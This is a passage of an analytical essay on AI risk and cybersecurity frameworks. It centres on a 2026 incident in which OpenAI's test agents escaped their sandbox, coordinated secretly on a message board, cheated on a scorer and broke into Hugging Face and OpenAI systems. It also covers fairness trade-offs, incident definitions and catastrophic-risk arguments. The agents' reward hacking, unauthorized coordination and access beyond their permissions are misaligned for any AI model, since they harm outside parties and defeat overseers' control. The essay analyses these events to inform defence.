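The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software. It measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, as Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block such work. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents. They had no direct internet access, but many could install software through a shared internal service.

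According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs started leaving one another notes on the shared service in May, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By late May some had reached the internet, and one internal team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it, as OpenAI admits in its technical report. A week later the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

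The next day the agents had a new message board. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack.

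The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and ran commands on 41 of its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), its staff later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a related test.

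On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. On 19 July an alert that seemed unrelated led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which by then had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

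METR found that many of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about an automatic scorer, so that they could fool it. Both companies had first believed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. These agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out the answers they were expected to submit, but thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

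METR's account of motives is less certain than its account of scale. OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the published findings. The transcripts were also so long that METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

### An ordinary breach for Hugging Face

For Hugging Face this was a break-in, and the CSF's functions applied unchanged. The company's monitoring software connected several unusual signals and flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff closed the flaws the intruder had used, removed its access, replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and checked that nobody had tampered with the software the company publishes. They also reported the attack to law enforcement.

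They did all this before they knew who was responsible. They would have needed to take the same steps in the same order against a criminal gang. The lack of human intent did not change the defence, although it may matter a great deal to a prosecutor.

AI did cause one problem in the response. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Other companies can prepare by choosing and testing such a model in advance, which fits easily into an existing response plan.

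### What OpenAI could have known beforehand

The event is harder to classify from OpenAI's side, because no outsider attacked the company and no person intended the intrusion. It also doesn't quite match Anthropic's examples of agents that do harm within their permissions, because by July these agents were plainly exceeding theirs. The first message board was closer to those examples. The agents wrote their notes with credentials OpenAI had given them, on a service OpenAI had told them to use, without exploiting any flaw.

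An asset list would have included the shared service, since OpenAI ran it and depended on it, but not Hugging Face's servers, which belonged to another company. Even for the shared service, an entry such as "supplies software packages" would not have shown that it also connected the agents to one another and, indirectly, to the internet. OpenAI also needed a map of connections. Under the CSF, organisations should keep one for authorised connections, but the agents' message board used an authorised connection in a way nobody had thought of.

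A threat model would have shown more, and OpenAI already had much of one. On 1 July, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that the company wanted to protect itself against intentional and unintentional attacks by its models, which might become "overzealous" in trying to help. The Stack reports that his talk dealt at length with strengthening the sandbox. The agents, however, left through the service that OpenAI had deliberately let them reach. OODA Loop quotes a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the general danger, but it had not planned for hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes to share what they learned, even though some had been doing so since May.

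The capability tests are the hardest evidence to reconcile with a framework based on thresholds. On 9 July, two days before the break-in, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's newest public model, could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself in testing. The incident doesn't disprove this, because the main part was played by an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Sol's part was smaller. But some Sol agents reused discoveries that other agents had posted, and testing one model at a time gives little evidence of what it can do with several hundred agents helping it.

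Tests had also detected a tendency to cheat. METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The cheating made Sol's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR was nevertheless reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, partly because OpenAI monitored its internal use of models extensively. But OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its agents' written reasoning were not running during the tests that led to the break-in.

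Under a frontier safety framework, a developer tests a model and then chooses safeguards to match the result. Here the test itself caused the harm, because OpenAI had removed safeguards to find out which ones the model would need. A developer therefore has to protect outsiders during the test, and assume that the model may be more capable than any test has yet shown. Several AI safety specialists told Fortune (Nolan, 2026) that the models seemed to have crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied this. Even if the specialists were right, OpenAI would have learned it too late to protect Hugging Face.

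All three methods also depend on someone acting on the result. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the shared service in July, they treated the service as the problem. They closed the known routes and restarted the tests that had led to the trouble. A security team that had found a human intruder would be very unlikely to give the intruder access again two days later.

### Competing explanations

Some security engineers think the incident had little to do with AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a "classic" failure of isolation. Engineers who build web browsers have assumed for decades that an attacker will eventually get out of the sandbox, so they add more barriers and watch for an escape. OpenAI put a model trained to find weaknesses next to a service that every agent could reach, and gave many of the agents the same credential. SANS Internet Storm Center's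 *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes the techniques as mundane, but the agents' ability to combine them unsupervised as new.

OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. This is a weak defence, because a good design allows for unknown flaws. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need direct access to the shared service. They could have asked a person, or a separate agent outside the sandbox, to put the packages they needed in a read-only location. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on the missed warnings. Either a better barrier or a decision to stop the run on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack.

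The isolation argument doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. Security engineers can answer that they don't need to know, just as a bank can build a vault without understanding burglars. That answer is sound for a hacking test, which OpenAI could have run on computers with no outside connection. It is weaker for a customer's agent that has to read email and use the web, because isolating that agent would make it useless.

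In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, denies that the agents ran amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In this view, the agents pursued the goal OpenAI had set but cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agrees that the agents had no malicious goals of their own, but says that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

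Both men were speaking in July, and METR's evidence from August favours Hobbhahn. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had already spent time on the message board, more than 90% took part. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others, which is hard to describe as doing what they were asked. Woodward is still right that they were trying to beat the test. Safety engineers would recognise the pattern from Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car that reaches the correct lane by forcing other drivers to brake.

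The car comparison also suggests who should answer for the result. The National (2026) reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared the incident to a chemical that eats through its container and spills into the neighbourhood. Nobody would ask what the chemical intended. Schneier, a security specialist, prefers to compare the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that a student released as an experiment and that disabled thousands of computers. The worm comparison is imperfect because the student wrote the worm to enter other people's machines, whereas nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's.

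OpenAI explains the incident in terms of both security and alignment, and its technical report has a chapter of lessons on each. On security, OpenAI concludes that companies need several independent barriers and should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack requires continuous human direction. On alignment, it blames four of the agents' habits: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

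Training may have encouraged the cheating. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded for a perfect answer. OpenAI later searched its records and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. These findings suggest a link, but OpenAI did not train a second model without those rewards to see whether it would behave better.

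OpenAI has an interest in this account because it can present the incident partly as proof of how capable its models are. SANS advised readers to treat the July announcement as marketing until someone corroborated it, and METR has since confirmed the main facts about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stress that its customers get better protection. In its own follow-up test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the model more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside its task. If that result holds up elsewhere, it supports the safety engineers' view that risk depends on both the model and its setting, so a rating for the model alone can mislead.

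### What one incident can settle

This one case disproves the assumption that an attack on another company needs a person who intends it, so a developer's threat model has to include its own models. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA already covers this problem within the CSF's pattern, so no new framework is needed.

The incident involved a breach, so it is a poor test of the argument that AI risk differs from cybersecurity risk because AI can cause harm without one. The damage was also limited and Hugging Face could repair it, so its successful recovery doesn't show that recovery would be possible after a disaster that kills people or destroys the organisation that has to respond.

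One case also can't show how often such things happen. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has had similar incidents, in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log these events systematically and investigate the causes of the worst. With enough records, researchers could compare companies that isolated their agents badly with companies whose training rewarded cheating. But OpenAI has tightened its isolation, monitoring and training all at once, so if its agents never break into another company, nobody will know which change was responsible.

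## Who defines harm and sets the tolerable level?

Commentators disagreed about why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody denied the break-in. Critics of the cybersecurity pattern think a security breach is a plain fact, whereas much AI harm is a matter of judgement, because people's values differ on what makes a system unfair or misleading. If they are right, staff may be unable to agree on what counts as a bad event, and an organisation that sets its own risk tolerance may be imposing its values on other people.

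### Two standards of fairness

The critics' best evidence is mathematical and comes from a dispute about software used in American courts. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high rating was about equally accurate for both groups, and both its claim and ProPublica's were largely correct.

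In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why this can happen. Four quantities describe how a program performs for a group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The precision, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
- The miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to label.
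- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly labels.

The first three determine the fourth:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of *N*, the program correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) reoffenders. It makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

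Suppose a program that predicts reoffending has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 35% in each of two groups of 1,200 people, but half of group A reoffend and only 40% of group B do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 390 | 312 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 260 | 208 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
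| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 43% | 29% |

A judge may call this fair because the label means the same thing in both groups, but a law-abiding defendant in group A may call it unfair because he is one and a half times as likely to get the label as one in group B.

The court could equalise the false positive rates by labelling more people in group B. If the program still correctly labelled 312 reoffenders there but wrongly labelled 43% of the others, it would make 312 mistakes. A label would be right 50% of the time in group B, compared with 60% in group A. The judge would have a good reason to take the label less seriously for group B, which is what the first standard was meant to prevent.

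*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, shows a similar conflict for programs that give each person a probability instead of a label. It considers three standards. A score of 70% should mean that 70% of the people who receive it reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. The paper proves that a program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. A program can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those cases.

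A more accurate program would harm fewer people but would not remove the choice. With a precision of 90% and a miss rate of 10%, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 6.7%. The gap is much smaller, but the first rate is still 1.5 times the second. As long as precision and miss rates are equal across the groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates, so the gap disappears only if the program makes no errors.

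Better data could matter more than a better program. Courts have records of arrests and convictions, not of every crime. If the police arrest people in group A more often for the same behaviour, the difference between 50% and 40% partly reflects policing, and if the true rates were equal, there would be no conflict. This is a serious objection to applying the theorem to particular groups. But a court would still have to choose a standard when the true rates differ, and nobody has a complete record of undetected crime, so nobody can be sure whether they do.

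Security teams also choose between kinds of error. A program that watches a network for intruders can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and reducing one usually increases the other. Because the organisation bears most of the harm from both, it can compare them and choose a setting. In the court case, different people lose under each standard, and the court cannot determine whose loss should count for more by calculating its own losses.

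In the AI RMF, NIST acknowledges that analysis can reveal a trade-off between trustworthy characteristics but can't resolve it, because that depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". It also notes that ideas of fairness differ among cultures and between applications, and that a system can treat demographic groups roughly evenly and still be unusable for people with disabilities. To achieve the framework's outcome on fairness, organisations only have to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Two courts could both achieve it even if one reported equal precision and the other equal false positive rates.

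### Changing the framework's list of harms

People also disagree about which harms belong in the framework. The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove three subjects from the AI RMF, under a heading about protecting free speech and American values. Supporters can argue that officials who label a claim "misinformation" may be suppressing a lawful opinion, and that an elected government is entitled to decide what federal guidance treats as harmful. Opponents can reply that false medical advice injures people whatever the government calls it.

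The instruction is harder to carry out than it sounds. The running text of the AI RMF doesn't contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change". NIST's 2024 companion profile for generative AI does discuss misinformation, but NIST describes its task as revising the main framework. The closest the main framework comes to climate change is an outcome on the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models. That outcome could stay if the instruction is read literally, but a broad reading would require removing it, along with several references to the planet.

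Diversity, equity and inclusion are easier to find. One of the six categories under Govern prioritises workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. Its first outcome is a team that is diverse in disciplines and experience as well as demographics. Its second is to define who oversees an AI system and what people's roles are. Deleting the whole category to remove the references to diversity would also remove this basic safeguard, which an organisation needs whether or not it is interested in diversity.

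These passages mostly concern who takes part in decisions. Harmful bias and discrimination are covered in separate sections, and it is unclear whether the instruction applies to them. In those sections, NIST says that fairness includes concerns for "equality and equity", so even a narrow edit might change how the framework describes fairness.

In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, NIST still described the revision as in progress. The original chapter on risk, which NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) reproduces, was still online with its wording on tolerance unchanged.

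The directed edits fit poorly with how NIST planned to maintain the document. NIST described the document as "consensus-driven" and promised a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028. It published the first version after a public request for information, three workshops and comments on two drafts. NIST may still consult the public about the new wording, but the White House chose the subjects to remove before any such consultation.

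The immediate effect may be small, because the framework is voluntary and laws against discrimination still apply. Another of the framework's outcomes is that organisations understand and manage their legal obligations. But an organisation that compares its current and target profiles could find that a gap had closed only because NIST had deleted the outcome. For example, a company that had never assessed the energy use of its models would no longer have that item on its action plan, even though its energy use hadn't changed.

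The government's view of the law can change too. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for employers that treats a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. If a court applied this additional standard of fairness to the program in the table, the program would narrowly pass, because 46% of group A and 57% of group B avoid the label, a ratio of 81%. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against unintended disparities. Officials can therefore turn a disputed value into a number that employers can test against, but a new government can easily weaken the rule.

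### The OECD's definition of an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to find a definition that different countries can share. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), it defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

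- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet, the OECD calls it an AI hazard.

This definition doesn't require an attacker or a fault. If a hospital used the sepsis program from the simulation and patients died, that would be an incident, though probably not under either half of the US federal definition. The engineering company's hiring model would qualify if it broke discrimination law. Because a series of events is enough, nobody would have to identify which rejected application the incident began with.

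The first two harms are about as factual as a security breach. Doctors agree that death is a harm even when they disagree about its cause. The other harms require more judgement. Discrimination laws differ, so the same hiring model could cause an incident in one country but not in another. Harm to communities has no obvious test. If a recommendation program shows voters increasingly extreme political videos, one government might count the resulting hostility as harm to a community, while another might see only citizens choosing what to watch.

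NIST's November 2026 report on AI incidents uses categories such as attack and malfunction, which mostly describe causes rather than harms. People with different politics may find it easier to agree on causes. An organisation that uses these categories still has to decide which results are harmful. For example, a program that recommends extreme videos because its owner wants more viewers is working as intended, but its results may still be harmful.

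### Breaches are contested too

Defenders of the cybersecurity pattern can reply that people also disagree about the harm a breach does. American courts have disagreed for years about whether people have suffered an injury if a hacker has stolen their data but not yet used it. Someone without a concrete injury generally can't sue for damages in federal court.

In 2017 a federal appeals court considered a lawsuit that sixteen customers had brought against the grocery company SuperValu after hackers entered its payment system. The court ruled that only one of them, who had found a fraudulent charge on his card, had shown an injury. The others had alleged that hackers took their card details, but the court did not think they had shown a substantial risk of identity theft.

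The Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) now shapes these cases, although it did not involve a breach. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 class members to businesses, while the alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in its files. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the first group could claim damages for the inaccurate files. It compared the alerts that were never sent to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a drawer.

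Under this ruling, people whose data was stolen can sometimes sue even if they don't claim anyone has misused it, because the Court also said that an intangible harm can be concrete if it closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), another appeals court used that reasoning to let a former employee sue after a hacker obtained her name and Social Security number, although she had not alleged that anyone had misused them. The court thought the exposure itself was similar enough to the publication of private facts, an old ground for a lawsuit.

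Securities law also contains a value judgement. Under 2023 rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Broadly, an incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft of 50,000 patients' records might be material for a small chain of clinics but immaterial for a giant insurer, though the patients would be equally exposed. The test measures importance to investors, so it can leave out much of the harm to everyone else.

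In all these cases, though, people argued about the consequences of an event that nobody denied. SuperValu's customers and its lawyers could agree that hackers had entered the payment system. Security analysts often give the same software flaw different severity scores, but they usually all accept that the flaw exists.

This distinction isn't perfect. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used his own valid password to search a licence plate database in exchange for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken the federal law against hacking, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reasons. The judges agreed on what he had done but disagreed about whether it was unauthorised access. The same uncertainty affects AI agents that use their permissions in unwanted ways.

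A defender could also point out that ProPublica and Northpointe argued about the same court records. On this view, the COMPAS dispute resembles a data breach without misuse, because in both cases people agree on the facts but disagree about whether they amount to harm.

SuperValu could remove the intruders and fix its payment system without waiting for the judges, because both steps were right whether or not the customers had suffered a legal injury. But a court that uses the program in the table must decide what fairness requires before it knows what to repair, because equalising the false positive rates would make the label mean different things for different groups.

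This difficulty affects only some AI harms. If an AI system prescribes ten times the correct dose of a drug, the hospital can withdraw the system without debating values. The CSF's assumption that people can recognise a bad event therefore holds for many injuries caused by AI, but fails for some disputes about fairness, speech and social harm. In those disputes, someone with the authority to choose a standard has to do so before staff can write incident criteria.

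### Tolerance for other people's losses

Even if people agreed on what counts as harm, they would still have to decide how much of it to accept. The CSF leaves that decision to each organisation, and NIST kept that approach in the AI RMF. The AI RMF defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk" in pursuit of its objectives. But it also says that residual risk, which remains after an organisation has taken precautions, directly affects users and communities, so the organisation that sets the tolerance may bear little of the risk.

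Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The company that runs it would bear $5 million of that in lost business and legal costs, and outsiders would bear the other $45 million. Better testing would eliminate the risk for $200,000 a year. The testing would prevent an average of $500,000 of harm each year, so it is well worth doing for society. But it would save the company an average of only $50,000 a year, so a company that honestly applied its own tolerance might decline to pay for it.

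NIST's framework reduces this problem a little by asking organisations to assess effects on individuals, communities and society, to let affected people report problems and appeal, and to tell affected communities about incidents. But parts of the framework still depend on the company's own risk tolerance. One outcome treats a system as fit to deploy only if its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which the company may have set itself. Another recommends consulting affected communities on assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk has less reason to consult people who might object.

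The outcome on residual risk has a smaller gap. Under it, organisations should document the risk that remains for companies that acquire the system and for end users. This leaves out an applicant whom the hiring model rejects. The recruiter is the end user, and NIST puts the applicant in a separate class of affected individuals, who may never interact with the system.

Before NIST finished the framework, the ACLU objected to the draft's "consultative" role for affected people. It wanted them to be key decision-makers, partly because tolerance for risk differs across an unequal society. It also wanted people to be able to refuse an automated assessment without penalty, correct false information and contest decisions. In the final version, NIST added that affected groups can help set boundaries for AI, but it still described them as a separate audience that informs the main one.

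Giving the affected community a decisive vote would not resolve every dispute. Members of group A and group B in the court example might reasonably vote for different standards, and somebody would still have to weigh one group's votes against the other's. For a chatbot with a hundred million users, even identifying the affected community is hard. The right to appeal is more practical, since a rejected applicant can use it without speaking for anyone else.

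Cybersecurity failures can also harm people who had no say in the security decisions. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and filling stations across the south-east ran dry. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country and exposed the data of about 190 million people. The attackers got in through a system that did not require a second proof of identity at login. Few of the patients had chosen to do business with the company or had any say in its security.

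The CSF has had to address such harm from the beginning, because NIST originally wrote it for critical infrastructure. Its assumption about tolerance was weakest in the industries it was meant for. The US government kept the CSF, but after the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, stopped relying on voluntary guidance and issued mandatory directives for important pipelines. Companies could still go beyond the minimum, but they could no longer accept more risk than the government allowed.

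Lawmakers could set similar minimums for AI, and NIST already tells organisations to follow legal limits on tolerance where these exist. Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason to add regulation to the framework, as it was for pipelines, and doesn't show that the framework has the wrong structure. But the regulator would often need to do more than it did for pipelines. Colonial has some reason of its own to prevent an attack that stops the fuel, because it would lose income, while a company can use a biased hiring model for years with little harm to its own business.

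A minimum is also easier to set where people agree on the harm. Motorists, the pipeline company and the government all wanted the fuel to flow, and could argue about how much to spend on protecting it. Catastrophic misuse of AI is similar, because almost nobody disputes that a biological attack would be terrible. Governments would still have to decide what probability of an attack to accept, which is difficult, but regulators of nuclear power and aviation are familiar with this kind of question. To limit violations of fairness, governments would first have to choose between standards of fairness, and any choice would leave some people worse off than another would have.

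## Can an organisation respond and recover after a catastrophe?

Colonial Pipeline restarted its pipeline five days after shutting it down, and the government then wrote stricter rules for other pipelines. The CSF's Respond and Recover functions depend on incidents ending this way, with the organisation surviving, repairing its systems and doing better next time. Some researchers think the worst AI failures would leave no later chance to do better.

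### The argument from a single chance

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). They take it as a law that every security system eventually fails. When a company's defences fail, the result is usually lost money or data, and occasionally a death, and the company can then improve its defences. They consider failures of narrow AI, which does a single job such as filtering spam, about as serious. But a machine far more intelligent than people might kill everyone the first time its controls failed. Cybersecurity therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while safety for such a machine requires preventing all of them.

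Suppose a system faces 1,000 separate attacks a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A bank can tolerate that if it loses a day's work each time an attack succeeds. If an organisation couldn't recover from a single successful attack, even a 1% chance each year might be too high, and defenders would have to cut the chance per attack a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, to achieve that. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think nobody can reduce the chance of failure to zero. They would prefer people to build only narrow AI, though they don't believe a ban on anything more general could work.

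The weakest part of Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's argument is the claim that safety is all or nothing. A control can fail without causing a catastrophe, as three of the four safety mechanisms did on the bomb that fell on North Carolina. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and took over part of the company's research systems, and people still shut them out. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker could correctly answer that those agents were nowhere near superintelligent, but then their argument applies only to machines that nobody has built yet.

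Stelling and colleagues make a more modest argument about systems that developers could build sooner. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power improved their safety rules by learning from accidents. Some harm from AI, such as a biological attack or a loss of control, could be irreversible or global, and people would then lose the chance to improve safety gradually. Models might also hide dangerous abilities or evade restrictions, so developers could miss the smaller failures that would have warned them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that developers may need to do more in advance than other industries do, though they don't demand perfection.

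### Severity, irreversibility and spread

Both versions combine several properties of a catastrophe, not all of which are a problem for the CSF. Severity alone, for example, doesn't prevent recovery or learning. If a burst dam kills thousands of people, engineers can still study the ruins and strengthen other dams.

Irreversible harm does not by itself prevent an organisation from responding and recovering. Security teams have always had to accept that some losses are permanent. When a thief publishes a clinic's patient files, for example, nobody can make them secret again, but the clinic can still fix the vulnerability, warn its patients and reopen.

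The CSF is less suited to harm that continues outside the organisation. Suppose terrorists used a hosted AI model to design a pathogen that caused an epidemic. The developer might close their account within minutes, confirm that its servers were working normally and achieve every outcome under Recover while the epidemic spread, leaving doctors and health agencies to contain it and treat the sick.

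| Event | Can the organisation stop the harm? | Can it restore what was lost? | Can anyone learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals encrypt a bank's data, but its backups work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief publishes a clinic's patient files | No | No | Yes |
| Terrorists release a pathogen that a model helped them design | No | No | Yes, if society survives |
| People permanently lose control of a far more capable machine | No | No | Probably not |

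The argument therefore depends on both irreversibility and spread, and severity determines how much they matter. The clinic's loss has both properties on a small scale, and society tolerates it. Only the last event clearly fits the claim that nobody gets a second chance. Governments could learn a great deal from an epidemic that killed a million people, but no sensible policy would rely on learning that way.

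### How close such harm is

The evidence is strongest for hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level lower. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the company's first model to reach Critical.

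InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tracks a model's progress through the stages of developing an attack.

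OpenAI released Astra anyway, with stronger protections, and initially let only a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. In a new test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But InfoQ also notes that Astra's written reasoning had become substantially less useful for monitoring it. If that continues, staff could find it harder to notice a problem in time to respond.

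Researchers can measure what a model knows about biology more easily than what an attacker could do with that knowledge. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biological and chemical risk too. It switched off the filters that block hazardous questions so that SecureBio, an outside group, could test the model. Sol scored higher on three of SecureBio's benchmarks than any model the group had tested before, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

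That is a reason for precautions, but it doesn't establish the probability of an attack. An attacker would also need materials, laboratory skill and time, and nobody can responsibly test the whole process by making a weapon. The hacking tests are much closer to real attacks, because a working attack on a browser is the same whether a tester or a criminal builds it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

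A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then do what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

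The developer can publish a safer version, but that won't help much, because someone who is misusing the model will want to keep the old copy. When a bank fixes a flaw in its app, by contrast, customers install the update because they don't want to be robbed. AISI also points out the benefits of open weights. A hospital can run such a model without sending patient data to another company, and safety researchers can study it in ways a closed model doesn't allow.

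Open models have trailed closed ones in hacking ability, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In July 2026 AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, giving them five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from some a data analyst might manage to others that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, rated its cyber capability as equal to that of a closed model of the same age.

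AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they have no active defenders. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

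In October, Lee and Barry (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a slightly larger gap. They used a newer model, GLM-5.3, and their own index of hacking ability, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that the gap widened. The gap also depends on the skill measured. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model only 93 days behind in December.

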